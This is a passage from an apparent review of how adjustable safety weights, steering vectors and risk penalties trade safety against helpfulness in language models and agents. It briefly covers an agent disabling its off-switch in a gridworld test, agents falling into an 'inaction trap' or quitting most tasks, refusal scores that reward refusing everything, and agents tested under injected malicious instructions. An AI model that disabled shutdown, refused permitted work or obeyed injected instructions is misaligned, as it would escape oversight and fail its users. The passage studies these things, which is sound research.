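| | Qwen3.5 9B | 1 / 1 | 0.287 / 0.110 | 1 / 5 | 0.027 / 0.020 |
| | Qwen3.6 27B | 0 / 0 | 0.483 / 0.233 | 4 / 5 | 0.073 / 0.030 |

Each sweep has ten steps, so the table covers 160 steps per method. LambdaMix has reversals on 9 of them and prompt conditioning on 65. On Qwen3.5 9B, LambdaMix's spans are about five to eleven times as wide as prompt conditioning's. The wider spans help explain the lower reversal count, because Karouzos and Aletras count any drop larger than a millionth as a reversal, and noise causes far more such drops on a nearly flat curve than on a steep one.

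Programs check the math results. LambdaMix has 4 reversals in 80 steps on math and 5 in 80 on the task with reward models. Its orderly response to the weight is therefore not an artifact of learned scorers, at least on math problems.

LambdaMix's weakest result is on Qwen3 4B. Harmlessness reverses direction three times, the same number as with prompt conditioning, and changes by only 0.319 over the full range of weights. An operator could not rely on that curve to make the model safer. LambdaMix still had the highest hypervolume of any method tested on that model.

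Other methods sometimes did better than LambdaMix. HoE trains a separate adapter for each objective and routes among these adapters and a merged version of them. On Olmo 3 7B, it had a higher hypervolume and wider spans than LambdaMix on both tasks, with one reversal in total, but it needs three training stages and three times as many responses. On the math task with Qwen3.5 9B, one way of merging two separately trained adapters gave no reversals and eleven non-dominated settings, while LambdaMix had two reversals and eight non-dominated settings. The merged models scored lower overall, with a hypervolume of 0.678 against 0.810 for LambdaMix, and had six reversals on helpfulness and harmlessness with the same base model.

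LambdaMix's results were mixed on the third task, in which a model rewrites comments to hide personal details while keeping the original wording. On Qwen3.5 9B, its hypervolume was 0.386, below the 0.395 of Panacea, a rival conditioned policy that also feeds the weight into its adapters. The cause seems to be the step that normalizes each reward within a group of responses. Without that step, LambdaMix's hypervolume rose to 0.438, the highest of any method, but privacy reversals rose from one to two, and on Qwen3.6 27B from none to three. The absence of reversals on Qwen3.6 27B with normalization is also less impressive than it sounds, because five of the eleven settings had identical scores, so changing the weight had no effect over almost half the range.

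### Why the weight has to do two jobs

During LambdaMix training, the weight determines both how the adapters are mixed when the model responds and how much each reward counts. Karouzos and Aletras tested these two roles separately on Qwen3.5 9B. When they varied only the mixture and kept the rewards balanced, the spans for helpfulness and harmlessness were 0.116 and 0.108. When they varied only the rewards and kept the mixture fixed, the spans were 0.138 and 0.175. When they varied both together, the spans were 1.931 and 1.982.

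The policy learns the same balance for every mixture if the rewards never change. If the mixture never changes, the policy gets no information about which balance a given response should have, so it learns an average.

Even a method that links the weight to the rewards can fail in a new setting. Karouzos and Aletras adapted MOC to their own training setup for comparison. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the adapted version had 38 reversals in 80 steps across the four base models, and no span above 0.58. He and colleagues had reported a perfect tau for the same two objectives. Among other differences, the adapted version used newer base models, a learning rate about 14 times lower, adapters of one eighth the rank, and a different way of estimating the value of each response.

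Lee and colleagues saw a similar result with MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also puts the weight in the prompt but learns by comparing pairs of responses. Its developers had reported a well-spread front with a larger model and longer training. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it, the front stayed collapsed even after more passes through the data. They suspect the result depends mainly on how readily the base model already changes its behavior when asked. A method's published curve is therefore weak evidence about a new model trained with the same method, so a developer has to measure the new model's curve directly.

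### Which weights to train on

A conditioned policy learns from the weights it meets in training, and Lee and colleagues show that the choice of weights can decide which parts of the curve work. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random weights that sum to 1. With two objectives, one parameter controls where the draws fall:

| Dirichlet parameter | Draws within 0.1 of either end | Draws between 0.4 and 0.6 |
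|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

A sampling parameter of 5 gave the best front of the three values tested on harmlessness and helpfulness, even though the policy almost never trained with weights near the ends of the range. The same value gave the worst result on humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Lowering it to 0.5 recovered much of the front. A developer who tuned the sampling on one pair of objectives and reused it on the other could end up with a policy that barely responds to changes in the weight.

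MAESTRO adjusts the distribution of weights during training. Before each policy update, it draws weights for eight prompts, generates responses and checks which weights get low combined scores. It then shifts the distribution toward those weights and draws new weights for 64 prompts to train the policy. It compares responses by something close to their rank within the batch, so that an objective with large scores doesn't dominate the choice of weights.

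Lee and colleagues describe this as training on the weights where the policy performs worst, but the combined score can be low even when the policy is doing as well as possible. For the file-deletion agent, the best possible combined score is 0.9 at either end and only 0.65 at equal weights, because a compromise can't maximize both objectives. MAESTRO would therefore train more on the middle weights even if the policy were already optimal there. A better target would be the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable one, but finding the best achievable score requires training a separate policy.

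Lee and colleagues report that the distribution concentrates on compromises rather than the ends. That makes the success on humor and helpfulness harder to explain, since sampling mostly from the middle had failed there. MAESTRO may have succeeded because it starts with all weights equally likely and shifts the distribution gradually, so the policy trains on the ends before the distribution narrows.

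The scores are good, and Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluation over five random seeds, which the other two teams did not report doing. The table compares MAESTRO with Bone Soups, a merging method that was its strongest competitor on the two dialogue pairs. The worst-served weight is the one with the lowest combined score among the eleven tested.

| Objectives | Hypervolume, MAESTRO | Hypervolume, Bone Soups | Worst-served weight, MAESTRO | Worst-served weight, Bone Soups |
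|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 0.760 | 0.407 |
| Humor and helpfulness | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.084 | 0.665 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.47 ± 0.03 | −0.282 | −0.184 |

On the two dialogue pairs, MAESTRO also had the highest average combined score at the requested weights, which is the executed expected utility defined in the discussion of hypervolume. So it gives users good responses at the weight they ask for. But Lee and colleagues report no rank correlation, reversal count or span, and a policy can have high executed utility even if its behavior barely changes with the weight. Their plots show broad curves on dialogue, which makes this problem unlikely on those pairs, but the plots don't quantify how reliably harmlessness rises from one setting to the next.

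On summarization, many of MAESTRO's settings dominate others, and Lee and colleagues argue that this is due to the objectives. They scored responses from the untrained starting model with both reward models and measured how often the models preferred the same response in a pair. For harmlessness and helpfulness, they agreed on only 26 percent of pairs, so gaining on one usually means losing on the other. For summary quality and faithfulness, they agreed on 44 percent, close to the 50 percent expected of unrelated scores. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary scorer with another one, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight, and even separately trained policies spread out only slightly.

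A narrow span can therefore mean that the policy does not respond to its weight or that there is little to trade off. The agreement check is an easy first step in telling these apart, since it needs only the base model and the two scorers. Training separate policies at the two ends gives stronger evidence. If those policies differ widely from each other but the conditioned policy does not vary widely between the same two ends, the problem is in the conditioning.

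### Steering a model that never learned a weight

Trained policies should also be compared with activation steering, which uses an adjustable number that the model was never trained to connect to a reward. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To steer the model, researchers average its activations on examples that show a trait and subtract its average activations on examples that don't. While the model writes, they add this difference to its activations, multiplied by a chosen strength that they can adjust like a control weight.

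*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested how steering strength affects 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviors included personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of well-known people. Bas and Novak built each steering vector from 200 examples, varied its strength from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 grade the responses for the target behavior, coherence and relevance to the question. The behavior typically grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate steering strength and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and approached zero at the highest strengths.

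Steering can work well on the rising part of the curve. Its average score for personality traits was 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 that the same model reached when prompted to play the part. Past the peak, each increase in strength weakens the trait. An operator who turned a steering vector for caution up to its maximum, expecting the most cautious behavior, could get less caution and unusable text. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, but the steering average appears to include strengths well past the peak and so overstates how much relevance is lost at a well-chosen strength.

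Limiting the range to the rising part would restore the order, but researchers have to measure where that part ends. The peak differs between kinds of behavior, and a few kinds, mostly formatting, kept improving at higher strengths. The peak also depends on how researchers build the vector. For one persona that Bas and Novak examined closely, vectors made from more examples worked at greater strengths. The distance between the two sets of examples predicted success poorly, with a correlation of only −0.045 with the trait score across the 50 behaviors. Bas and Novak also cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that some vectors push behavior opposite to the intended direction.

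Refusals show another problem with scoring safety by a single number. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the MOC group) looked for features in Qwen3 models that are active when the models refuse a request. They report that strengthening selected features steers the models toward refusal. But their test counts a refusal as a success whether the request is harmful or harmless, and it detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry."

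That is a reasonable way to test whether a feature causes refusals, but it would be a poor safety score for an adjustable policy, because a model that refused every request, or apologized and then produced gibberish, would score perfectly. To see whether a higher setting makes the model more careful or merely less useful, an evaluator has to plot separate curves for refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and coherence.

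None of the three teams that trained conditioned policies reports coherence separately. Their policies have some protection against incoherence that steering lacks, because training penalizes drift from the starting model and nonsense probably gets a low helpfulness score. But the helpfulness score has no effect when its weight is zero, which is the setting an operator would choose for maximum safety.

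## Agents that use tools: task success against compliance

An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, so small differences in risk per action add up. Suppose each action has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, independently of the others. Over 50 actions, about 61 percent of tasks end without harm. If a higher weight on safety cuts the risk per action to 0.5 percent, that share rises to 78 percent. An evaluator who grades single actions would hardly notice the half-point difference.

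The steps also depend on each other. An agent that starts by asking which files matter will face different choices from one that starts by deleting them, so a small change in the weight that alters the first step can change the whole plan. Safety is also hard to judge from an average, because most runs do no harm and a few do a great deal. The average can look good while the worst cases get worse.

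### A penalty that selects a path

The clearest example of plan switching comes from a method that decides which tools an agent can see. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), Iyer and Babu give each tool a risk value: 0 for reading, 1 for reversible changes, and 4 for irreversible or external actions such as sending email or transferring money. At each step, the software looks for the path to the goal with the lowest score:

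score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Compare a risky path that uses one high-risk tool with a safe path that uses none. The safe path has the lower score when

safe steps < risky steps + 4λ

which rearranges to

λ > (safe steps − risky steps)/4

The switching threshold for λ is the number of extra steps divided by the risk avoided. Paths in Iyer and Babu's benchmark have at most six steps, so a safe path can be at most five steps longer than the shortcut. When the safe path avoids a risk of 4, the highest threshold is 5/4 = 1.25, where the two paths tie. If the shortcut uses a medium-risk tool, the safe path avoids a risk of only 1, and the highest threshold is 5.

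An operator can therefore calculate in advance when the agent will change its plan, which is rarely possible with a trained policy. But adjusting the control changes the plan in sudden jumps, like the staircases in the theory section.

Iyer and Babu tested six values of λ from 0 to 4 on 182 tasks, using a scripted agent. Success was 0.89 up to λ = 0.5 and 1.00 from λ = 1. The difference is 20 tasks, the same as the number built around a risky shortcut, so all the shortcut tasks apparently switched between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Tasks with more varied detours would switch at different values of λ, so their average success could look smooth even though each task still switched abruptly.

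Raising λ, the penalty on risk, increased task success because a separate gate hides every risky tool until a trusted step, such as user confirmation, authorizes it. When λ is too low, the path search picks a risky shortcut, the gate blocks it, and the agent gets stuck. The gate keeps unauthorized exposure at zero for every λ, so raising λ doesn't improve safety by that measure. The risk-weighted count of visible tools rose from 0.23 per step at λ = 0.5 to 0.34 at λ = 2, probably because an agent that gets further reaches more authorized risky tools. The monotonicity theorem covers the risk of the path the search selects, but the gate changes what the agent then does.

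Iyer and Babu call this sweep a frontier between safety and success, but it looks more like a threshold that λ has to exceed. They also tested seven language models, but only at λ = 2, so the sweep doesn't show how a real model responds to the penalty.

A similar ratio appears in Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their agent weighs the usefulness U of each action against a penalty Δ, which measures how differently a group of smaller models scores that action and a cautious default. An action stops beating the default when λ reaches

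[U(action) − U(default)]/Δ(action)

Each situation has its own threshold, so an average over many situations can change gradually. In one system, the operator sets a target violation rate and the software adjusts λ during the run. Its tests used text games with labels for unethical actions. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 percent produced violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for an unrestricted agent. Game reward rose from 39.5 to 49.0 to 55.5 as the target loosened, and the unrestricted agent earned 54.0. The reward figures have margins of 7 to 13 points, so the loosest target did not measurably reduce reward compared with the unrestricted agent.

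### Too little penalty, and too much

Sweeps of a side-effect penalty go back to small grid worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals:

reward = task reward − λ × (change in that ability)/(the ability it would keep by doing nothing)

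Separate agents were trained at different values of λ. At low values, agents began to cause side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it stayed stuck. Above λ = 1, agents never reached the goal. Reaching it earns 1 point but ends the episode, so the agent can't achieve any other goal. The fraction of other goals it can no longer achieve is then 1, and the total reward is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

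One of the five test environments has an off-switch that the agent should leave alone, even though the agent will then be shut down before reaching its goal. The learning agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it never completed a task in the other environments, so no single λ worked in all five. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment passed all five tests at λ = 0.67. The learning agent failed because it compared acting and waiting over a single step, which missed most of the later effect of disabling the switch.

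An earlier paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), searched over penalty strengths and kept the best value for each penalty in each environment. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but it doesn't show the tradeoff curve an operator would need.

Language-model agents can also end up doing nothing. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty for bad actions and no reward for the outcome led to zero task success on every seed, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". An operator who sets the safety weight to 1 in an ordinary weighted sum also removes the reward for the outcome. *RLVP* recommends penalizing specific, checkable actions, keeping the outcome reward, and giving credit for required steps that the agent completes.

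A moderate penalty can make agents safer without simply making them do less. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favors for each other, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favors cut their share of the favors granted from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, while the share of favors granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. If both figures describe the same requests, harmful favors fell by 17 per 100 requests, from 34 to 17, and granting fewer favors accounted for only about 3 of that drop. But the comparison has only two settings, with and without the penalty, so it can't show how large a penalty would start to produce inaction.

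### A line through forty trained models

Plaut studied the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness by training agents toward each goal. The experiments use ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model imitates the tools and another grades every run from 0 to 3 on each goal. Plaut collected runs from 27 models, paired better runs with worse ones, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 to prefer the better run in each pair.

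Each of the four models went through five training programs at two strengths, which gives forty trained models after averaging over repeated runs. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini served as evaluators, and each graded only agents that had trained on the other's scores, so agents could not raise their grades by exploiting the quirks of the evaluator they trained on. The table shows Plaut's results for the stronger training, averaged over the four models and both evaluators.

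| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Average of both scores | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |

Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo earlier safety training, but 84 percent of the safety gain remained, perhaps because the helpfulness training was weak. By itself, it barely changed average helpfulness. Plaut doubts this explanation, but the averages make it look fairly plausible.

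Across all forty trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness lie close to a downward-sloping straight line, which accounts for 77 percent of the variation (R² = 0.77). Models trained on both scores together fell on the same line. No model clearly improved on both scores. The largest joint gain, averaged across evaluators, was 0.13 points of helpfulness and 0.16 of safety, for NeMo 12B after helpfulness training. Better behavior was possible, since the training data included runs from GPT-5.1, which averaged 2.60 on helpfulness and 2.51 on safety when Qwen graded it. However, training on both scores used only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal, so its failure to improve both is weak evidence that the tradeoff is unavoidable.

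Each point on this line is a different model, and an operator can't move between them by changing a control weight, so the line is not a tradeoff curve for an adjustable policy. The order of training isn't a weight either, because it has no intermediate setting between "safety, then helpfulness" and the reverse. A single policy with a weight might barely move along the line as the weight changes, or might move along it in the wrong order.

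Three of the programs come closer to a curve, because training on helpfulness, on the average of both scores and on safety amounts to separate policies with weights on safety of 0, 0.5 and 1. With the stronger training, safety rises and helpfulness falls across these settings on all four models. With the weaker training, Phi 4 is an exception. Its safety-only version scores higher than the balanced one on both safety (2.38 to 2.23) and helpfulness (2.03 to 1.76). A strong correlation across many models can hide a reversal like this in one of them.

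### Permission to quit

Prompts offer an easier way to control the tradeoff. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on ToolEmu with three prompts: the standard prompt, one that added permission to quit, and one that said the agent must quit if it can't rule out harm or needs more information. Compared with the standard prompt, permission to quit raised average safety by 0.17 points. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03.

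If the prompts count as three settings, each of the 12 models has two steps, for 24 in total. Safety fell on five of those steps, by at most 0.06, which could easily be noise. The overall change from the first setting to the last varied much more between models, so the same instruction can strongly control one model and have no useful effect on another. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the strict prompt and ended slightly below its starting score.

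The small loss in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of its tasks under the strict prompt, yet lost only 0.015 points of helpfulness. Plaut, a coauthor of the quitting study, later found that ToolEmu's original helpfulness instructions essentially measure whether the agent completed the task safely, and removed the references to safety. If the quitting study used the original wording, unsafe successes already scored badly on helpfulness, so an agent lost little by quitting instead.

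### Mean safety and tail safety

Agents with very different risks can have the same average safety score. On ToolEmu's scale, 3 means almost no risk, 2 means a possible mild risk and 0 means a likely severe one. An agent that scores 3 on half its tasks and 2 on the rest averages 2.5. An agent that scores 3 on five tasks out of six and 0 on the sixth, where it might send a large payment to the wrong account, also averages 2.5.

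Tail safety measures only the worst outcomes, for example the average harm in the worst 1 percent of runs. It can move in the opposite direction from the mean. Suppose that at a low weight on safety, 100 of 1,000 tasks each cause 1 unit of harm. At a higher weight the agent avoids all of these, but one task goes badly wrong and causes 50 units:

| Weight on safety | Mean harm per task | Mean harm in the worst 1 percent |
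|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 1 |
| High | 0.05 | 5 |

Mean harm halves, but tail harm becomes five times as large. An operator who raised the weight to prevent disasters would have made them worse, and a curve of mean safety would show no reversal.

The monotonicity theorem applies only to the harm measure in the policy's objective. If a policy exactly maximizes task success minus λ times mean harm, mean harm never rises with λ, but tail harm can. If the objective uses tail harm instead, the guarantee covers tail harm but not mean harm. A developer who promises that raising λ makes an agent safer should therefore say which kind of harm the promise covers. For agents that can move money or delete records, limiting tail harm is usually more important. It is also harder to test, because a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has only a 7 percent chance of appearing in a test of 72 tasks,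 the size of Plaut's test sets. Overman and Bayati similarly acknowledge that their method, which controls the long-run rate of violations, is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, build the tail into the control itself. Each task gets a risk budget B. Before a step, their software samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action, estimates the cost of each and averages the costs above a quantile cutoff α. At α = 0.95, these are roughly the worst 5 percent. The step goes ahead if

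average cost of the worst outcomes ≤ B − cost of the steps so far

Otherwise the agent tries another action, and after repeated rejections it gives a safe fallback response and stops. (The average gives more weight to worse outcomes, but at this cutoff the weights differ by only about 5 percent.)

Pan and colleagues varied the budget B from 5 to 10,000 with the cutoff α at 0.95, and varied α from 0.99 down to 0.25 with B at 20. They tested Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 under attacks that add malicious instructions to the user's request. On all four models, a larger budget or a lower cutoff increased utility and reduced safety. Lowering the cutoff has this effect because it mixes ordinary outcomes into the average, which makes a dangerous action look milder.

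Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing an adjustable control on a language-model agent over a wide range. But the benchmark's main safety measure, the share of attacks that succeed, is a mean. Pan and colleagues also plot tail costs, which are lower for their method than for its rivals, but they compare methods rather than settings, and they use the same scorer that their method relies on. It is still unknown whether tail safety tracks the control's setting.

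Replacing the tail measure with a plain average raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 40 to 72 percent, and the rate rose on the other three models too. Part of the increase may come from a looser check, because a plain average is never higher than the average of the worst outcomes, so more steps fit within the same budget. A looser check would not explain why performance on harmless tasks also fell on three of the four models.

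A shared budget can even cause reversals in task success. Suppose an agent first considers an action that uses 15 units of the budget and later needs one that uses 6. With a budget of 20, the early action passes and leaves 5, so the agent can't finish. With a budget of 14, the check rejects the early action, the agent finds an alternative that uses 2, and 12 remains for the step it needs. The stricter setting is both safer and more useful here because the check evaluates each step separately instead of planning the whole task.

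### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a single tool-using agent to take a compliance weight as an input and tested it across the full range of weights. *AgentLTL* (2026) trains agents on a weighted sum of compliance with procedures, correct answers and closeness to a reference sequence of tool calls, but its main experiments use one fixed set of weights. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a single search agent with an adjustable input, but that input is a limit on tool calls, and the agent plans its searches to fit it.

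The same design could work for compliance, but the results would be harder to check because judging whether an agent behaved safely usually takes another model or a person, whereas software can count tool calls. Computing time is probably an obstacle too. Plaut's experiments on a single benchmark took about 400 GPU-days, and measuring rare failures at each of eleven settings would require far more test tasks than the 72 that Plaut used per run.

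## New prompts and new environments

Developers mostly measure tradeoff curves on prompts or simulations that resemble the training data. When operators then use the policy on prompts, tasks or environments unlike those, three things can change. The available tradeoffs may get worse. The settings may change order, so that more weight on safety no longer brings more safety. And a given weight may produce a different level of safety than it did in the developer's test.

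### Quality, order and level

Suppose the developer tested the file-deletion agent on laptops, where the weights 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 produce behaviors A, B, C and D. A company then runs it on three other kinds of machine, with these invented results:

| Machine | Task success as w rises | Safety as w rises | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 | |
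| File server | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.60 | Quality of the front |
| Lab computers | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.13 | Order of the settings |
| Photo archive | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.30 | Level of safety at w = 2/3 |

On the file server, the agent still has all its old behaviors, but raising the weight no longer produces them in order. On the lab computers, raising the weight still makes the agent safer, but even at its most cautious setting it is less safe than it was on a laptop at w = 1/3. In the photo archive, safety is unchanged at w = 2/3 but falls when the weight is raised to 1, so a company that only uses w = 2/3 would not notice a problem until it raised the weight.

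If every setting kept exactly its old level of safety, the settings would also keep their order. But small changes in level can reverse the order of closely spaced settings. Two settings that scored 0.70 and 0.72 on laptops, for example, could score 0.72 and 0.70 elsewhere.

How much each failure matters depends on the operator. One who can remeasure the curve and build a new lookup table can tolerate a scrambled order, but one who sets the weight once and leaves it alone mainly needs the level to stay the same.

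### Front quality in changed environments

The most extensive evidence on front quality comes from simulations. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, introduced the MORL-Generalization benchmark and tested eight algorithms in six domains with five random seeds each, though not every algorithm could run in every domain. During training, properties such as gravity or floor friction changed at random after each episode.

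Raw hypervolume is a poor way to compare environments, because a slippery floor may limit what even a perfect agent can do. Teoh and colleagues therefore compare each agent with the best front known for the same environment. They estimate that front by pooling the non-dominated results of specialists, agents trained in that environment alone. Then they rescale every objective:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

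Here "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest scores on that objective along the specialists' front. The normalized hypervolume generalization ratio is

ratio = hypervolume of the agent's rescaled points / hypervolume of the specialists' rescaled front

with (0, 0) as the reference point when there are two objectives. A ratio of 1 means that the agent covers as much as the specialists do. The table gives the best algorithm's score in each domain, averaged over the middle half of the results.

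| Domain | Objectives | What changes | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Landing, stability, fuel for two kinds of engine | Gravity, wind, engine power, starting position | 0.66 |
| One-legged hopper | Speed, torso height, energy | Body masses, joints, floor friction | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | Speed, energy | Body masses, joints | 0.41 |
| Lava maze | Avoiding lava, saving time | Layout, value of each goal | 0.37 |
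| Two-legged cheetah | Speed, energy | Body masses, floor friction | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros | Progress, coins, game score | Stage | 0.07 |

Most of the test environments lie within the range that the agents trained on, often at its edges. Teoh and colleagues deliberately kept only one environment out of training, stage 3-3 of Super Mario Bros. It resembles three of the training stages, so an agent that had learned to interpret the screen should have managed, but the ratios there were close to zero. They conclude that the agents had memorized particular stages. This may be right, but the best ratio over all the test stages was only 0.07, so the agents had little skill to transfer.

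A low ratio can also exaggerate the failure, because a point that falls below the specialists' worst score on even one objective adds nothing to the hypervolume, however good it is on the others. In Super Mario Bros, the best algorithm averaged higher, at 0.47, on a similar ratio that uses expected utility instead of hypervolume. In the lava maze, the expected utility ratio was the lower of the two, and the best algorithm scored only 0.06 on it. Recordings from one maze showed that algorithm wandering more or less at random across the three goals, while a specialist took efficient routes.

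The rescaling can also hide a loss of safety. It places the reference point exactly at the nadir of the specialists' front, so the two ends of a two-objective front add nothing to the ratio. Suppose specialists on a new machine could achieve all four of the file-deletion agent's behaviors. An agent that achieved only B and C there would get a perfect ratio of 1 despite losing its safest setting, while one that achieved only A and D would get 0.

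Like hypervolume, the ratio doesn't show whether the settings are in the right order. For algorithms that take a weight, Teoh and colleagues drew a random weight for each test episode. They could have used the same episodes to compute a rank correlation between weight and score.

Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) ran a smaller test in *BEAVER* on simulated heating and cooling systems that trade comfort against energy cost. They trained a controller in a warm marine climate and tested it in five others. Hypervolume was 1 to 15 percent lower in those climates, and expected utility was 1 to 10 percent lower. In the warm humid climate, sparsity was about 38 times as high as in the training climate, so the controller had probably lost part of the middle of its range.

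Liu, Umenberger and Chen have no specialists to compare with, unlike Teoh and colleagues, so part of each drop may come from the climate itself. Their test with different wall insulation makes this plausible. One of five buildings had a lower hypervolume than the rest (8.49 against at least 9.27, in units of ten million), and training on varied walls raised it only to 8.59. Either the training method doesn't help much, or that building doesn't allow much better control.

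### When the average hides a reversal

A curve's order can break off-distribution even if the policy responds to every prompt exactly as before. Suppose that a higher safety weight helps on 90 percent of the developer's test prompts, where the share of safe responses rises from 0.70 to 0.80. On the other 10 percent it backfires, and the share falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The developer measures an average of

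0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.69

at the lower weight and

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75

at the higher one, and reports that safety rises with the weight. An operator whose users send the two kinds of prompt equally often gets 0.65 at the lower weight and 0.55 at the higher one. In general, if a share p of the prompts is of the kind that backfires, the change in average safety is

0.10 × (1 − p) − 0.30 × p = 0.10 − 0.40p

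The curve reverses once p exceeds 25 percent.

A developer can guard against this by publishing a separate curve for each kind of prompt, along with the number of prompts used to estimate it. Operators can then weight the curves by their own mix of users. They can also see when a setting meant to increase safety reduces it for one group, which may be unacceptable even if the average improves.

Small groups need extra prompts. In a test with 200 prompts, only 20 would belong to the group that backfires. With new prompts at each setting, the standard error of the difference between two settings is

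√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) = 0.15

so the fall of 0.30 is only two standard errors, and a developer who checks many groups would see falls like that by chance. With 200 prompts from the group itself, the standard error is about 0.05.

This also assumes that someone knows which groups to look at. Obvious candidates are languages, topics, and harmful versus harmless requests, but the split that matters may be one nobody thought of. An evaluator can look for it by measuring the weight's effect on each prompt separately. Researchers have done this for activation steering.

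### Steering from prompt to prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most about a model's personality or attitudes. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured how far the model favored the answer that shows the target behavior, fitted a straight line to the seven results, and recorded its slope. A negative slope means stronger steering pushes the model away from the behavior.

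In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Sampling noise can't explain this, because Tan and colleagues read the model's preference from the scores it assigns to the two answers, without sampling any text. Part of the explanation was that steering worked better on some datasets when the target answer had the label A, and on others when it had the label B. This happened even though the training examples were evenly balanced between the labels.

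*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern with steering vectors built in seven different ways for 36 of these behaviors. All seven had a positive effect on average, but steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent between datasets. The paper mostly compared one steering strength with no steering, so its result covers a single step of the control.

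They also found a warning sign that developers can check for before deployment. A steering vector is an average of activation differences, and it works less reliably when those differences point in scattered directions. The average then represents the behavior poorly, and steering shifts the model's behavior the wrong way on more prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behavior. But those experiments also use Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the share of reversals may be quite different in current models.

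Tan and colleagues also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior, and applied vectors they had built without those instructions. Behaviors that were easy to steer without the instructions were mostly still easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. These correlations compare behaviors with each other, so they don't show whether the settings for any one behavior stayed in order. On average, steering was weaker under the new prompts.

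Steering transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts, although the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because operators usually steer a model to get behavior it would not show by itself.

There seems to be no comparable count of reversed prompts for policies trained with a control weight. Evaluators who run the same prompts at every setting already have most of the data needed to make one, but they would need several responses per prompt to tell real reversals from sampling noise.

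### Trained and merged language models

Few studies of language models with a control weight have tested the full tradeoff curve on an unfamiliar dataset. The closest tests usually change something other than the dataset. Lee and colleagues, for example, changed the objectives named in the instruction.

Lee and colleagues' main results suggest a risk with unfamiliar prompts. MAESTRO's lead over other methods was largest on the dialogue dataset with the longer prompts. They explain that the weight appears at the start of the prompt, so all the text after it can weaken its effect, and they credit their training method with keeping the weight effective on long prompts. If they are right, a policy trained on short questions might respond less to its weight when the prompt includes a long document or pages of tool output.

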